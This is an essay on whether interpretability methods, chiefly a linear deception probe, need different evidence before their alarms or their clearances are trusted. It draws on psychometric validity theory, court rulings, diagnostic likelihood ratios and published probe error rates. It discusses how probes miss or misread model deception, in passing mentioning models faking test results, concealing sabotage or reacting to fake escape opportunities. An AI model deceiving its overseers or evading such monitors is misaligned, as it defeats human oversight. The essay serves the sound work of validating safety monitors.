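# Can the validity of an interpretability method depend on how its output is used?

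## The objection and the terms it uses

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model while it works. An interpretability method is a procedure for drawing conclusions about a model from its internal activity and not only from its output. Developers want these methods because the text a model writes can look harmless when the processing behind it is not. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) gives another reason for his team's work at the AI developer Anthropic: as models grow more capable, more of their thinking is missing from their written reasoning, so people who can only read the text may catch fewer problems.

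A method of this kind may indicate that a model is deceptive, or it may find no sign of deception. One view is that the warning needs less testing behind it than the reassurance. A smoke alarm that goes off too easily is a nuisance, but nobody should call a house fireproof because a cheap smoke alarm is silent. The objection is that a method either measures what its makers claim or it doesn't, and if it doesn't, its warnings are worth no more than its reassurances.

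### A promise and a probe

Suppose a developer is close to releasing a new language model. Its staff run the model through a large set of test conversations and score every reply with a deception probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity. The developer has publicly promised to hold back the release and investigate if the probe fires, meaning that it flags a reply as deceptive. The probe is fairly new, and the staff have tried it on only a few sets of examples. One of them argues that they know enough about the probe to justify an investigation if it fires, but not enough to justify telling the public that the model is honest if it never fires. A colleague thinks this is confused. She says that if the probe does detect deception, they can trust it whether or not it fires, and if it doesn't, they shouldn't trust it at all.

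The case is invented, but people in the field discuss similar ones. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* considers a deception probe that fires suspiciously, for example more often when testers give the model a fake opportunity to escape. The author doubts that such a finding would persuade enough people to take strong action unless it led to bad behaviour they could see and understand. The finding might still be useful in other ways, the author says, such as by triggering an existing, well-enforced commitment. To make that kind of commitment, the developer has to decide what counts as good enough evidence before anyone knows what the probe will find.

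According to the essay, even a method with excellent theoretical and experimental support would probably fail to convince people. The colleague in the invented case instead thinks the alarm may be worthless even if it convinces people.

Developers use evidence from inside their models when they judge whether to trust those models. When Anthropic set goals for assessing whether its models behave as it intends, it was only moderately confident of meeting the interpretability parts, and warned that applying the techniques to a new model might take longer than the time available before release. Anthropic has since reported that interpretability methods are an important part of those assessments.

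### What a probe reads

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses to compute its own. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect one thing, such as a knowing falsehood.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) gives the recipe for one widely used example, a probe from the research organisation Apollo Research. The researchers start from a contrast between honest and dishonest versions of factual responses. They collect the activations at every token of a response except the last five, and fit a logistic regression to them. Logistic regression is an old and simple statistical method. It gives each activation a weight, adds up the weighted activations and squeezes the total into a score between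 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Training finds weights that give high scores to the dishonest examples and low scores to the honest ones. To judge a whole reply, the staff combine its token scores, for instance by averaging them, and the probe fires if the result passes a threshold they have chosen.

The weights track whatever best separates the two sets of examples, which may not be deception, so the choice of examples matters a great deal. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* compares eight earlier probes for truth, lying and deception, all linear like the one above, and finds that they differ most in the make-up of their training data. Some that their developers present as deception probes are in effect trained to detect lies.

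Lying and deceiving are different. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, 2025), the paper behind the Apollo probe, studies strategic deception, in which a model attempts to induce false beliefs in its users to pursue a goal. This is close to the standard definition of deception in philosophy, which *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) gives as intentionally causing another agent to form a false belief. An estate agent who answers every question truthfully but keeps quiet about the flooding has deceived the buyer without lying, so even a perfect lie detector would miss the deception. A probe can therefore respond to something other than what it is named for, and the objection is about that mismatch.

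### Alarms, clearances and bars

An alarm is an output indicating that the target property is present. In the running case, an alarm means the probe has fired. A clearance is a conclusion that the property is absent, which someone draws because the method raised no alarm.

The probe produces only scores, and a person has to decide that low scores mean the model is honest before clearing it. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) makes a similar distinction for a monitor that reads a model's text rather than its activations, and so is not an interpretability method. The monitor returns "none" whenever the evidence does not clearly distinguish deception from an innocent explanation, and its instructions state that "none" does not certify a response as correct, safe or ethical. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend the same care with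 interpretability methods. They give the example of a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and announces that it found no deception circuit (a group of connected parts that together produce deception). Because the circuit may be in the other 70%, they recommend that the team report which parts it searched and not claim that no such circuit exists.

Developers still have good reason to want clearances, because they need some basis for deciding to release a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's safety framework in which a claim that the model has good values can help to show that the risk is acceptable. The developer supports that claim partly by finding that the model has shown "sufficiently minimal indications" of misaligned behaviour such as deception or scheming. This finding is a clearance, whether the evidence comes from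 a probe or from reading transcripts.

A validation bar is the evidence a method needs before people may rely on its output for a stated purpose. Barez and colleagues recommend several checks for probes. Researchers can retrain the probe with different random seeds and different samples of training data to see whether the results hold. They can test it on kinds of input unlike those in training, and look for other features that the training examples happen to share. They can also alter the activations along the direction the probe reads and see whether the model's behaviour changes as it should if the model uses what the probe has found. A bar would specify which of these checks a probe must pass and how well. No widely accepted standard does this yet, so the developer in the running case would have to write its own. Barez and colleagues concede that any particular pass mark may lack a theoretical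 basis.

A commitment is a developer's advance promise to take a stated action if a stated finding is made. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the usual form: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if it needs time to add them. One of its examples is a model that could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Such promises are a key part of developers' safety frameworks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). These examples concern what a model can do, whereas the promise in the running case depends on a finding about deception, which is harder to pin down. A developer can also drop a voluntary promise, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause development when it rewrote its safety policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

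### Counting a probe's mistakes

A probe can wrongly flag an honest reply or miss a deceptive one, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how often it makes each error. The table below shows 10,000 replies, 1,000 of them deceptive.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive replies | 568 | 432 | 1,000 |
| Honest replies | 180 | 8,820 | 9,000 |
| Total | 748 | 9,252 | 10,000 |

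Sensitivity is the share of cases with the property in which the method raises an alarm, here 568 out of 1,000, or 56.8%. The false-positive rate is the share of cases without the property in which it raises an alarm, here 180 out of 9,000, or 2%. The prior probability is the probability someone assigns to the property before knowing the method's output. For a reply drawn at random from this set, it is 1,000 out of 10,000, or 10%.

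The prior here is made up, but the two error rates come from *AgentDecept* (2026), which tests probes on records of AI agents using tools under pressure. The probe looks for falsification in the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as that model replays what agents running on a different model, Gemini, had done. The table simplifies a little by treating both figures as rates per reply, although the researchers measured false positives on single neutral turns and sensitivity on whole runs.

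Both rates depend on the threshold. When the researchers tightened it so that the probe fired on 1% of neutral turns, sensitivity fell from 56.8% to 18.9%. In the table, that would leave 189 true alarms, 90 false ones and 811 missed deceptive replies, or about four in five. The probe misses this many even though its AUROC is 0.979, which means that a randomly chosen deceptive case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one about 98% of the time.

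The prior matters as much. If only 100 of the 10,000 replies were deceptive, the same probe at the looser setting would raise about 57 true alarms and 198 false ones, so most of its alarms would be wrong even though the probe had not changed. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) similarly argues that anyone who claims 99% accuracy for software that detects faked video and audio should state the threshold setting and how common fakes were in the test.

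These figures also show that the promise in the running case must be more specific. A probe with a 2% false-positive rate will fire about 200 times on 10,000 replies from a perfectly honest model, so a promise to act on any single alarm would stop every release. The developer has to specify the number of alarms or the particular test that will trigger action. "The probe fires" is shorthand for whatever result the developer specifies.

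Good error rates do not establish what a probe measures. Researchers calculate them on labelled examples, and a probe can score well by responding to something that tends to accompany deception in those examples.

### The argument

The staff member who wants two bars can give two reasons. First, a false alarm causes a delay and some wasted work, while a false clearance may lead to the release of a deceptive model. Second, people follow up alarms, so further checks can expose a false one, but they tend to stop looking after a clearance. Her colleague's full objection follows.

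1. A method is valid if it measures what it claims to measure.
2. Whether it does is a fact about the method and its target, and nothing that anyone does with the output changes it.
3. If a method does not measure its target, neither its alarms nor its clearances are evidence about the target.
4. A validation bar is a demand for evidence of validity.

Therefore the bar must be the same for both uses, and a lower bar for alarms conceals a validity gap.

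Premise 1 is close to the ordinary meaning of construct validity in psychology, where researchers often want to measure things they cannot observe directly, such as personality traits. A measurement has construct validity if it accurately reflects the phenomenon its designers intend it to measure, an idea that *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces to Cronbach and Meehl (1955). In the running case, the phenomenon is deception.

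Premise 2 is intuitive. A bathroom scale that reads three kilos too high does so whether its owner is dieting or weighing a suitcase. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) describes a related view from the theory of testing. The psychometrician Denny Borsboom asks whether a real property causes the measurement, and he objects that including the consequences of using a test makes validity far too broad. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes how other theorists, including Michael Kane, attach validity to the interpretation or use of a score. If they are right, premise 2 is false as it stands.

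The objection depends mostly on premise 3, which has some experimental support. *Position* (2026), a paper on weak evidence in research on misaligned AI, reports tests of the Apollo probes on replies that contained falsehoods but no intent to deceive. Some replies were sarcastic, some came from a game of giving only wrong answers, and in others the model translated or recited a deceptive line that somebody else had written. The probes often fired. If the developer's probe behaves the same way, an alarm shows that something about the reply resembles a falsehood, and a low score shows that nothing does. The objector concludes that neither result bears on whether the model is trying to mislead anyone. The step from "responds to the wrong thing" to "no evidence at all" is doubtful, because a probe that responds to something correlated with deception may still provide some evidence of deception.

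Both reasons for having two bars depend on that step, so the objection challenges both. If an alarm carries no information about deception, the developer might as well investigate models chosen at random, however little trouble a false alarm causes. Follow-up checks that start from such an alarm are no more likely to find deception than checks that start anywhere else.

Premise 4 moves from a claim about methods to a claim about standards. If validity is a single fact about the probe, and the bar requires evidence of that fact, then there can be only one bar. The staff either have enough evidence that the probe measures deception or they don't. The charge of concealment follows from this. A developer that describes its probe as "validated for raising alarms" leads readers to think someone has shown that the alarms indicate deception. According to the objection, nobody has, because a probe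 with that evidence could also pass the bar for clearances.

The objection leaves open how high the single bar should be. The developer could require as little evidence for a clearance as it now requires for an alarm, but then it could clear a model using a barely tested probe. Or it could require as much evidence for an alarm as for a clearance, but then the probe could not trigger the promise until the staff had tested it far more thoroughly. The colleague presumably wants the stricter standard, which would mean that the developer ignores the probe until that testing is done, even if it fires.

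## Whether validity belongs to a test or to a use of it

The colleague first claims that a method is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, and that whether it does so depends on the method and its target, not on how people use the output. Psychologists and exam designers have disagreed about both claims for roughly a century.

Psychologists needed a theory of validity because they can't check a questionnaire the way a grocer checks a scale, by putting a known weight on it. To check an anxiety questionnaire that way, they would need people whose level of anxiety they already knew. Psychologists call an unobservable property like anxiety a construct. Deception by a language model is also a construct, because someone reading a transcript can see that a sentence is false but can't see whether the model was trying to mislead anyone with it.

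### Validity as a fact about the test

The colleague's best support comes from *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004), which says that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the measurement outcomes. *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment* (Hathcoat, 2013) quotes a fuller wording that uses "if and only if", under which a test that fails either condition is not valid.

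Borsboom argues in his doctoral dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, that nobody can measure something that doesn't exist, and that if intelligence exists but differences in it don't affect people's IQ scores, then the IQ test measures something else, or nothing.

Borsboom separates validity from validation. Validity is a property that a test has or lacks, much as a sentence is true or false, and validation is the work people do to find out. A test could therefore be valid before anyone had gathered evidence, or invalid despite many encouraging studies. If he is right, the colleague's second claim holds. If the developer decides to use the probe only to trigger investigations, nothing inside the probe or the model changes, so deception affects the scores as much or as little as it did before. Usefulness doesn't make a test valid either. Borsboom points out that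 the Wechsler intelligence test comes in a heavy box that would be useful for hitting people, but that this isn't what anyone means by asking whether the test is valid.

On this account, a test needs more than correlation to be valid. In 1946 the psychologist J. P. Guilford wrote that a test is valid for anything with which it correlates. Borsboom objects that in the social sciences nearly everything correlates a little with everything else, so every test would be somewhat valid for every purpose. In his example, someone measures the loudness of thunder. The readings will probably track the brightness of the lightning perfectly, because both depend on the violence of the discharge and the observer's distance from it. But the instrument responds to sound, and would still do so if the lightning were invisible.

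A deception probe could be measuring something that only correlates with deception. Researchers judge the probe by how well its scores separate replies they have labelled deceptive from those they have labelled honest, which shows only that the scores correlate with the labels.

The colleague's definition is closer to Borsboom's than to the account of construct validity that Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl published in 1955. Cronbach and Meehl wanted to avoid claiming that constructs are real things with effects. In their account, a construct gets its meaning from a network of laws that connect it to other constructs, and a test has construct validity if its correlations with other tests match that network. Borsboom illustrates this with a theory in which intelligence is positively related to general knowledge and negatively related to criminal behaviour. If IQ scores correlate at 0.5 with a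 knowledge test and at −0.4 with months spent in prison, they match the theory without any claim that intelligence exists. He objects that psychology has no theories precise enough for this, and that far too many constructs would fit the same pattern. Theories of deception in language models are hardly more precise. If a probe fires more often when a model is under pressure, that is equally consistent with the probe detecting deception and with it detecting pressure.

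### The two conditions and the deception probe

On the Amsterdam account, the probe can be valid only if deception exists in the model. Borsboom cannot see how a test could measure people's attitude to nuclear energy if attitudes don't exist. Deceiving someone requires an intention to mislead, so if language models have no intentions, they cannot deceive, and no deception probe could be valid however well it scored. A model may also use quite different internal processes to flatter a user, fake a test result and conceal sabotage. The word "deception" would then cover several attributes, and a probe could be valid for only one of them.

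Differences in deception must also cause differences in the probe's score, a condition that is easier to satisfy than the colleague would like. If an intention to mislead makes the model write a falsehood, and processing the falsehood raises the score, then deception has caused the high score. Borsboom requires only that the attribute play a causal role somewhere in the chain of events that leads to the measurement. A plain falsehood detector would therefore seem to count as valid for deception, at least for deception by lying. *Position* showed that such probes also give high scores to sarcasm and recited lines, but those are additional causes, and Borsboom holds that bias and unreliability have no direct bearing on validity.

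The same detector doesn't flag a model that misleads a user with true statements, like an estate agent who never mentions the flooding, so its score doesn't vary with this kind of deception. The definition leaves unclear whether the detector is still valid for deception, because it doesn't specify how much of the variation in deception the score must reflect. The natural answer is that the detector is valid for lying but not for other kinds of deception, which implies that its makers gave it the wrong name.

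Other mistakes are plainer. Suppose all the deceptive training examples came from role-play prompts and all the honest ones from ordinary questions, so the probe learned to recognise role-play. That probe fails the causal condition outright, because the model's deception didn't produce the role-play; whoever assembled the data put the two together. The probe will still score well as long as researchers test it on data assembled in the same way.

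Checking the causal condition takes a different kind of research from computing error rates. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden want researchers to study the processes through which the attribute affects the score. Hathcoat describes their example, a task in which children say which way a balance will tip. Developmental psychologists have theories about which strategies children use at different ages and which problems children get wrong with each strategy. They can therefore compare a child's pattern of errors with those theories.

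Interpretability researchers should be good at testing Borsboom's condition, since they can look inside what they are testing and psychologists can't. But one of their standard checks tests a different causal link. Altering a model's activations along the direction a probe reads shows whether those activations affect behaviour, whereas Borsboom's condition concerns what affects the activations. To test that, researchers would need to change whether the model is trying to mislead while keeping its words the same, and see whether the probe's score changes. Having a model recite someone else's deceptive line comes fairly close, because the falsehood remains but the intention to mislead is presumably gone. In those tests, the probes often fired anyway.

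Hathcoat also points out that a cause of differences between people need not cause differences within one person. Differences in extraversion may explain why two people answer a questionnaire differently, but if one person's extraversion never changes, it can't explain why her answers differ from one day to the next. Probes raise the reverse problem, because researchers usually train a probe on different replies from a single model, whereas a release decision is about the model as a whole, perhaps compared with its predecessor. A probe could sort one model's lies from its honest replies and still be a poor guide to which of two models lies more, if ordinary replies score higher in one of them.

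Suppose the probe passes all this. The colleague said that if it really detects deception, the staff can trust it whether or not it fires. The theorists who best support her view of validity don't support this claim. In the 2004 article, they state that claiming validity for a test does not mean claiming that it is reliable, predicts adequately or is free of bias, and Borsboom limits the question of validity to whether a test measures the right attribute, not how well it does so. If falsification drives the scores of the falsification probe described earlier, that probe is valid on the Amsterdam account. At its stricter setting it still misses about four cases in five, so the staff should not clear a model because the probe did not fire.

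### Validity as a judgement about an interpretation

Most specialists in testing now apply the term "validity" to the interpretation and use of test scores. In an influential definition from 1989, the psychologist Samuel Messick called validity an overall judgement of how far evidence and theory support the inferences and actions that people base on test scores. Three American professional bodies for education and psychology publish the field's reference work, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The 2014 edition, as quoted in *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016), defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations of scores for proposed uses. Under this definition, evaluators judge those interpretations and "not the test itself".

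On this account of validity, the colleague's second claim is false, because the probe has no validity apart from how its output is read and used. The staff can only ask whether a particular reading of the output is well enough supported for a particular purpose. Messick's version also treats validity as a matter of degree, unlike Borsboom's. Messick allowed that some useful constructs have no counterpart in reality, so on his account a team that doubted whether models have intentions could still use the word "deception" if it helped them predict something.

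Michael Kane turned this view into a procedure. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, asks test users to write out what he calls an interpretation/use argument, which sets down every step from the score to the decision along with the assumptions behind each step. They then look for evidence for and against the assumptions. *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, which applies Kane's approach to AI, puts the logic in one line:

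M ∧ A → I

M is the measurement, A is the set of assumptions, and I is the inference that someone wants to draw. Two people can start from the same M and need quite different assumptions because they want to draw different inferences. Kane compares the steps to the spans of a bridge, because if one fails, it doesn't help that the others are sound.

Shepard retells his example of an algebra test that a college uses to place new students. High scorers go straight into calculus and low scorers take remedial algebra. The college is assuming that calculus requires algebra, that the test covers the relevant algebra and that the remedial course teaches it. A less obvious assumption is that the high scorers wouldn't do better in calculus if they took the remedial course too. If they would, sending them straight to calculus is a mistake, even if the test measured their algebra accurately.

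Here is the same exercise for the two things the staff might do with the probe.

| | "It fired, so we should investigate" | "It never fired, so the model is honest" |
|---|---|---|
| What the scores must show | High scores are more common in deceptive replies than in honest ones | Any kind of deception that matters would have produced a high score |
| What the test conversations must include | The conversation in which the probe fired | The situations in which the model would deceive people after release |
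| What the threshold must achieve | Few enough false alarms for the staff to look into them | Few enough misses for the public to rely on silence |

The right-hand column requires further evidence, which no amount of support for the left-hand column would provide. For example, a staff member could show beyond doubt that high scores are more common in deceptive replies without learning anything about the kinds of deception that leave the score unchanged.

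Under Kane's approach, the evidence needed depends on how much somebody claims, so alarms won't always face a lower standard. Hathcoat imagines twenty exam questions on statistical testing. If a teacher reads the scores as a record of what students learned in one course, it may be enough to check the questions against the course objectives. If administrators read the same scores as a measure of aptitude, or use them to place students in programmes, they need much stronger evidence. Similarly, a developer that announced one alarm as proof of a scheming model would be claiming far more than "we should investigate" and would need correspondingly stronger evidence.

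### Separating what a score means from what to do with it

Gregory Cizek, who works on educational measurement, thinks the official definition of validity conflates the question of what test scores mean with the question of whether anyone should use them for a given purpose. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, he argues that evidence on one question cannot make up for a lack of evidence on the other. For example, pupils might have to pass a biology exam to get a high-school diploma. A close match between the questions and the syllabus helps to show that the scores reflect knowledge of biology, but it doesn't show that a school should withhold diplomas from those who fail. If the exam requirement persuaded more pupils to stay in school, that would be a benefit, but it wouldn't show whether the questions matched the syllabus.

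Cizek also borrows a medical example, in which the accuracy of a raised PSA reading from a blood test as a sign of prostate cancer is a separate question from the consequences of treating the man.

He does allow that people can learn what a score means by using a test. In an experiment he takes from the psychologist Robert Guion, men and women packed golf balls from an assembly line. The line stood so close that the men, who had longer arms on average, were too cramped to work quickly, and more of them failed. The results showed that the "packing speed" scores partly reflected arm length. Staff who looked into the probe's alarms might similarly discover that it responds to sarcasm, which would already have been true before they used it.

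Cizek partly supports each side of the argument about the probe. He holds that support for the meaning of a score has to come first, and that it would be "professionally reckless" to use scores whose meaning is unsupported or unclear. This strongly supports the colleague, since it implies that a probe nobody has checked should not trigger anything, not even an investigation. But Cizek also wants a separate justification for each use, and he counts false-positive and false-negative rates as part of that justification, along with the costs of testing and the alternatives to it. The staff would then need one body of evidence on what the scores mean, which would serve both an alarm and a clearance, and further evidence for each of those uses.

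Cizek's procedure starts from a statement of what the scores are supposed to mean, and the staff may need to claim less in that statement to raise an alarm than to give a clearance. For an alarm, they could claim only that "this reply resembles replies in which models have lied", which a few well-chosen data sets could support. A clearance needs a stronger claim, because a reply that resembles no known lie may still be a new kind of lie.

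Shepard doubts that anyone can keep the two questions apart, because people design tests for a purpose. A test for comparing the school systems of several states has to be fair to all their curricula, while a test for deciding where to place a child needs to be most precise around the pass mark. She sees no reason to consider purpose when designing a test and then ignore it when judging whether the design worked. She argues that even Cizek's evidence about what scores mean depends on purpose. He counts a comparison of the questions with the curriculum as such evidence, but the researcher has to know which curriculum to use. It will be the new state standards if the purpose is to track a district's progress towards them, and the old standards if the purpose is to award diplomas to pupils who studied under them.

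The probe's threshold illustrates her point. Somebody has to choose it, and the choice favours one use over another. A high threshold suits a team that wants few false alarms but makes the probe useless for clearing models. The colleague can correctly answer that the underlying scores are the same whatever the threshold. But the promise in the running case concerns whether the probe fires, which is undefined until somebody sets the threshold.

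Shepard also objects to the Amsterdam definition because scores usually have several causes. If an IQ score depended on both intelligence and how much a child had practiced similar questions, most people would count the effect of practice against the test's validity, but the definition does not allow for this. The same problem arises with the probe that fires at sarcasm.

Her last argument is that specialists have taught courts, officials and parents to ask whether a test is valid, and these people take the word to mean something like "adequate for its purpose". She calls it a bait-and-switch to assure them that a test is valid while meaning only that the named attribute causes some of the variation in its scores. A developer that told the public its deception probe was valid, meaning this in the Amsterdam sense, would mislead nearly everyone who heard it. However, Shepard doesn't want validity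 to cover everything, and she leaves out what a test costs, for instance.

### Courts and medicine

Since at least 1971, courts have been asking what a test is valid for. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that used intelligence tests to choose employees for better jobs. The tests had a discriminatory effect on Black workers, and the company had no evidence that scores were related to job performance. Chief Justice Burger wrote that a test must measure "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". A year later, in *Larry P. v. Riles*, a federal court in California issued an injunction against using IQ tests to place Black children in classes for pupils then labelled mentally retarded. Shepard comments that the tests might have been valid measures of intelligence in another context, but were not valid for determining whether a child could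 benefit from ordinary lessons.

The Supreme Court stated the point generally in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), its leading decision on when judges may admit scientific testimony. The Court said that testimony must be scientifically sound and must also "fit" the question being decided, and it warned that validity for one purpose doesn't automatically carry over to another. For example, knowledge of the moon's phases can help establish whether a certain night was dark, but without further grounds it can't help establish that a person was unusually likely to behave irrationally that night.

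Drug regulators work in a similar way. The US Food and Drug Administration qualifies a biomarker, a measurable sign of some biological state, only for a stated "context of use", which specifies what kind of marker it is and what part it will play in developing a drug. A blood marker that helps a company pick trial patients whose disease is likely to get worse may be no good for judging whether the drug worked.

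These cases show that validation for a purpose is ordinary practice, but they are weaker evidence against the colleague's position than they seem, because in most of them a new purpose brings in a new property to measure. The darkness of a night is a different property from a person's state of mind, and general intelligence is different from competence at a particular job. Borsboom could accept every one of these rulings and say that the evidence was valid for one attribute and not for another. An alarm and a clearance from the probe both concern deception, and the colleague claims that the standard for validity can't differ when the property is the same.

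A closer parallel is D-dimer, a blood test doctors use when they suspect a clot. If a clot already looks unlikely, a low result lets them rule it out. A high result doesn't establish that there is one, because infection, surgery, pregnancy and old age can also raise the level, so they send the patient for a scan. Doctors need separate evidence for ruling a clot out and for confirming one, even though both uses concern the same condition. The test is better at the first, so raising an alarm is not always the less demanding use.

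### Recent work on AI evaluation

Two recent papers on AI evaluation follow Messick and Kane. One of them, *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treats Borsboom's and Kane's accounts of validity as complementary. Borsboom's concerns what has to be true of the world for a measurement to succeed, and Kane's concerns how people can be justified in drawing a conclusion from a measurement. The paper uses Kane's account because it is about justification.

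Its case studies show that the same test can support one conclusion well and another poorly. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled images that researchers have used for years to compare image-recognition programs. When another team rebuilt the collection using the original method, the programs did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. So the scores are good evidence that one program is better than another, but weak evidence of how often either will be wrong. Both conclusions rest on the same test of the same skill, classifying images.

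The other case is even closer to a clearance, because the conclusion rests on a failure to find something. In 2017 sociologists ran a contest to predict how teenagers' lives would turn out, using a survey that had followed more than 4,200 families for fifteen years. The organisers received 160 models. On a scale where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than guessing the average, the best score was 0.23 for whether a household had suffered material hardship and 0.03 for whether a parent had lost a job. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, anyone who concludes from such scores that these outcomes are unpredictable must first show that the models were varied enough, that there were enough data and that the survey had recorded the relevant facts about people's lives. A single model that predicted the outcomes well on fresh data would have been enough to show that some prediction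 was possible. Inferring honesty from a probe that detects nothing requires the same kind of extra evidence, since the probe or the set of conversations may be too limited to reveal dishonesty.

Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of results, not to a benchmark, a judge or a model, and that evidence for one use doesn't validate the others. His own benchmark tests whether models can tell an instruction from a quoted one. He offers it for diagnosing faults in test items and evaluators, and says the evidence doesn't warrant using it to certify a model for deployment. In effect, he requires less evidence for finding problems than for giving assurance. The evidence he would want before anyone relied on the results includes an analysis of "error asymmetries" and of false reassurance.

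His pilot shows why. He had a language model grade 54 outputs and compared its verdicts with his own. The two agreed on between 66.7% and 98.1% of the outputs, depending on what was being graded. But most outputs posed no risk, and on the few he had marked as risky, the exact agreement was zero. A developer who saw only the overall figures might have thought the grader fit to clear a model. The results are weak evidence about probes, because the pilot is tiny, the reference labels are his own provisional judgements, and the grader read text rather than activations. But a good average could hide the same kind of failure in any detector used mostly on harmless cases.

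### How much of the dispute is about a word

Part of this disagreement is only about vocabulary. Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh come close to showing this in *Validity and Truth*. They point out that calling the interpretation "IQ scores measure intelligence" valid just means calling it true, and they then define a valid test as one for which that sentence is true. Anyone can translate between the two ways of talking, and choosing one over the other doesn't change any fact about the test.

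That paper ends by conceding that whether IQ scores "measure" intelligence depends partly on which theory of measurement one adopts, and that neither logic nor evidence forces the choice. This would trouble the colleague, because if so, whether the probe measures deception is not purely a fact about the probe and the model. But Borsboom later wrote that he no longer subscribed to this conclusion and replaced it with the causal definition, and the colleague is entitled to adopt that later view.

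Suppose the staff agree to reserve "valid" for a test whose scores vary because the named attribute varies. The staff member who wanted two standards of evidence can still state her position without that word. She thinks they have enough evidence to investigate if the probe fires, but not enough to tell the public that the model is honest if it doesn't. Neither claim is that the probe's scores measure deception, so neither follows from the probe being valid or invalid without further premises about error rates, coverage and what the staff will do next. Borsboom accepts something like this about selection tests. Cizek quotes him and Mellenbergh as writing in 2007 that validity may play an important role in selection decisions but "cannot by itself justify them".

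The objection's fourth premise, that a validation bar is a demand for evidence of validity, fails here. The staff set a bar to decide whether they may rely on an output for some purpose, and on the account of validity that suits the colleague best, validity is only part of what they need to know. To get from one fact to one bar, she needs a notion of validity that is both narrow enough to be a single fact about the probe and broad enough to settle whether the staff may rely on it, but she can't have both at once.

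Much of her position still holds. Using a score cautiously doesn't create a causal link between deception and the score. If the probe responds to role-play, it does so in an early-warning system as much as in a press release, and "validated for raising alarms" means nothing without evidence about what sets off the alarms. That evidence bears on both uses, so the staff need it for alarms as well as for clearances.

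She can no longer argue that a requirement shared by both uses must be identical in each. She can still hold a narrower position, that a probe which fails the causal condition should not count as valid for either use. The probe that learned to detect role-play fails that condition completely. Its alarms may still be useful, depending on how often role-play and deception occur together in the model that the staff are about to release.

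## What an alarm and a clearance are worth when a method misses its target

According to the objection's third premise, a method that doesn't measure its target gives no evidence about it, whether it fires or not. Borsboom's thunder example suggests that this is too strong, because someone behind closed curtains could make a good guess at how bright a lightning flash was from how loud the thunder was. An output is evidence of deception if it is more common with deception than without it, and that can be true whatever the method measures.

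### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an output is when the property is present than when it is absent. A probe that either fires or stays silent has two of them. If s is its sensitivity and f is its false-positive rate, they are:

alarm: s / f

silence: (1 − s) / (1 − f)

To apply a ratio, the staff convert their prior probability into odds by dividing it by the probability that the property is absent. They then multiply the odds by the ratio and convert the result back into a probability. For example, a prior of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, so an output with a ratio of 19 would raise the probability of deception to 50%.

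Doctors use the same ratios to judge diagnostic tests. Baeyens, Serrien and colleagues (2019), in *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing*, explain that a ratio of 1 means the test was uninformative. They also report a rule of thumb that a positive result is strong evidence if its ratio is above 10 and weak evidence if it is between 2 and 5. A negative result is strong evidence if its ratio is below 0.1 and weak evidence if it is between 0.2 and 0.5.

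One of their examples, the O'Brien test, is nearly worthless. It is a physical examination for a particular injury to the shoulder joint. In pooled studies, it was positive in 66% of patients who had the injury and 64% of those who didn't, so the ratio is 1.03 for a positive result and 0.94 for a negative one. A doctor who looked only at the 66% might think the test was fairly good.

A long list of confirmed alarms can mislead in the same way. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) describes a screening programme at the Department of Energy. Of the first 2,000 employees tested, 85 had readings that suggested deception, and all of them then admitted to minor breaches of security rules. Some officials took this as proof that the test was highly accurate. But people had repeatedly told the review committee that almost everyone with a security clearance has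 broken some minor rule. If so, examiners might have got just as many admissions by questioning 85 employees whose readings were clean.

A low false-positive rate isn't enough to make an alarm informative. Baeyens and colleagues argue that how strongly a positive medical test points to disease also depends on the test's sensitivity and on how common the disease is. They are objecting to a rule taught to medical students, that a positive result on a highly specific test (one that seldom fires on healthy people) rules the disease in. A probe that fires on 1% of honest replies and 1% of deceptive ones gives few false alarms, but an alarm from it doesn't make deception any more likely.

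### Where the objection is right

The probe in that last example also has worthless silences, as does any method with worthless alarms. Suppose f is strictly between 0 and 1, so that honest replies can produce either output. If the alarm's ratio is 1, then s = f, so 1 − s = 1 − f and the ratio for silence is also 1. The same steps in reverse show that if silence is worthless, so are alarms.

The colleague is therefore right about a method whose output is unrelated to its target. Both ratios are 1, so neither an alarm nor a clearance should change anyone's mind, and nobody could justify using the method for alarms but not for clearances.

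For any other method, the two ratios differ from 1 by different amounts:

alarm: s/f − 1 = (s − f) / f

silence: 1 − (1 − s)/(1 − f) = (s − f) / (1 − f)

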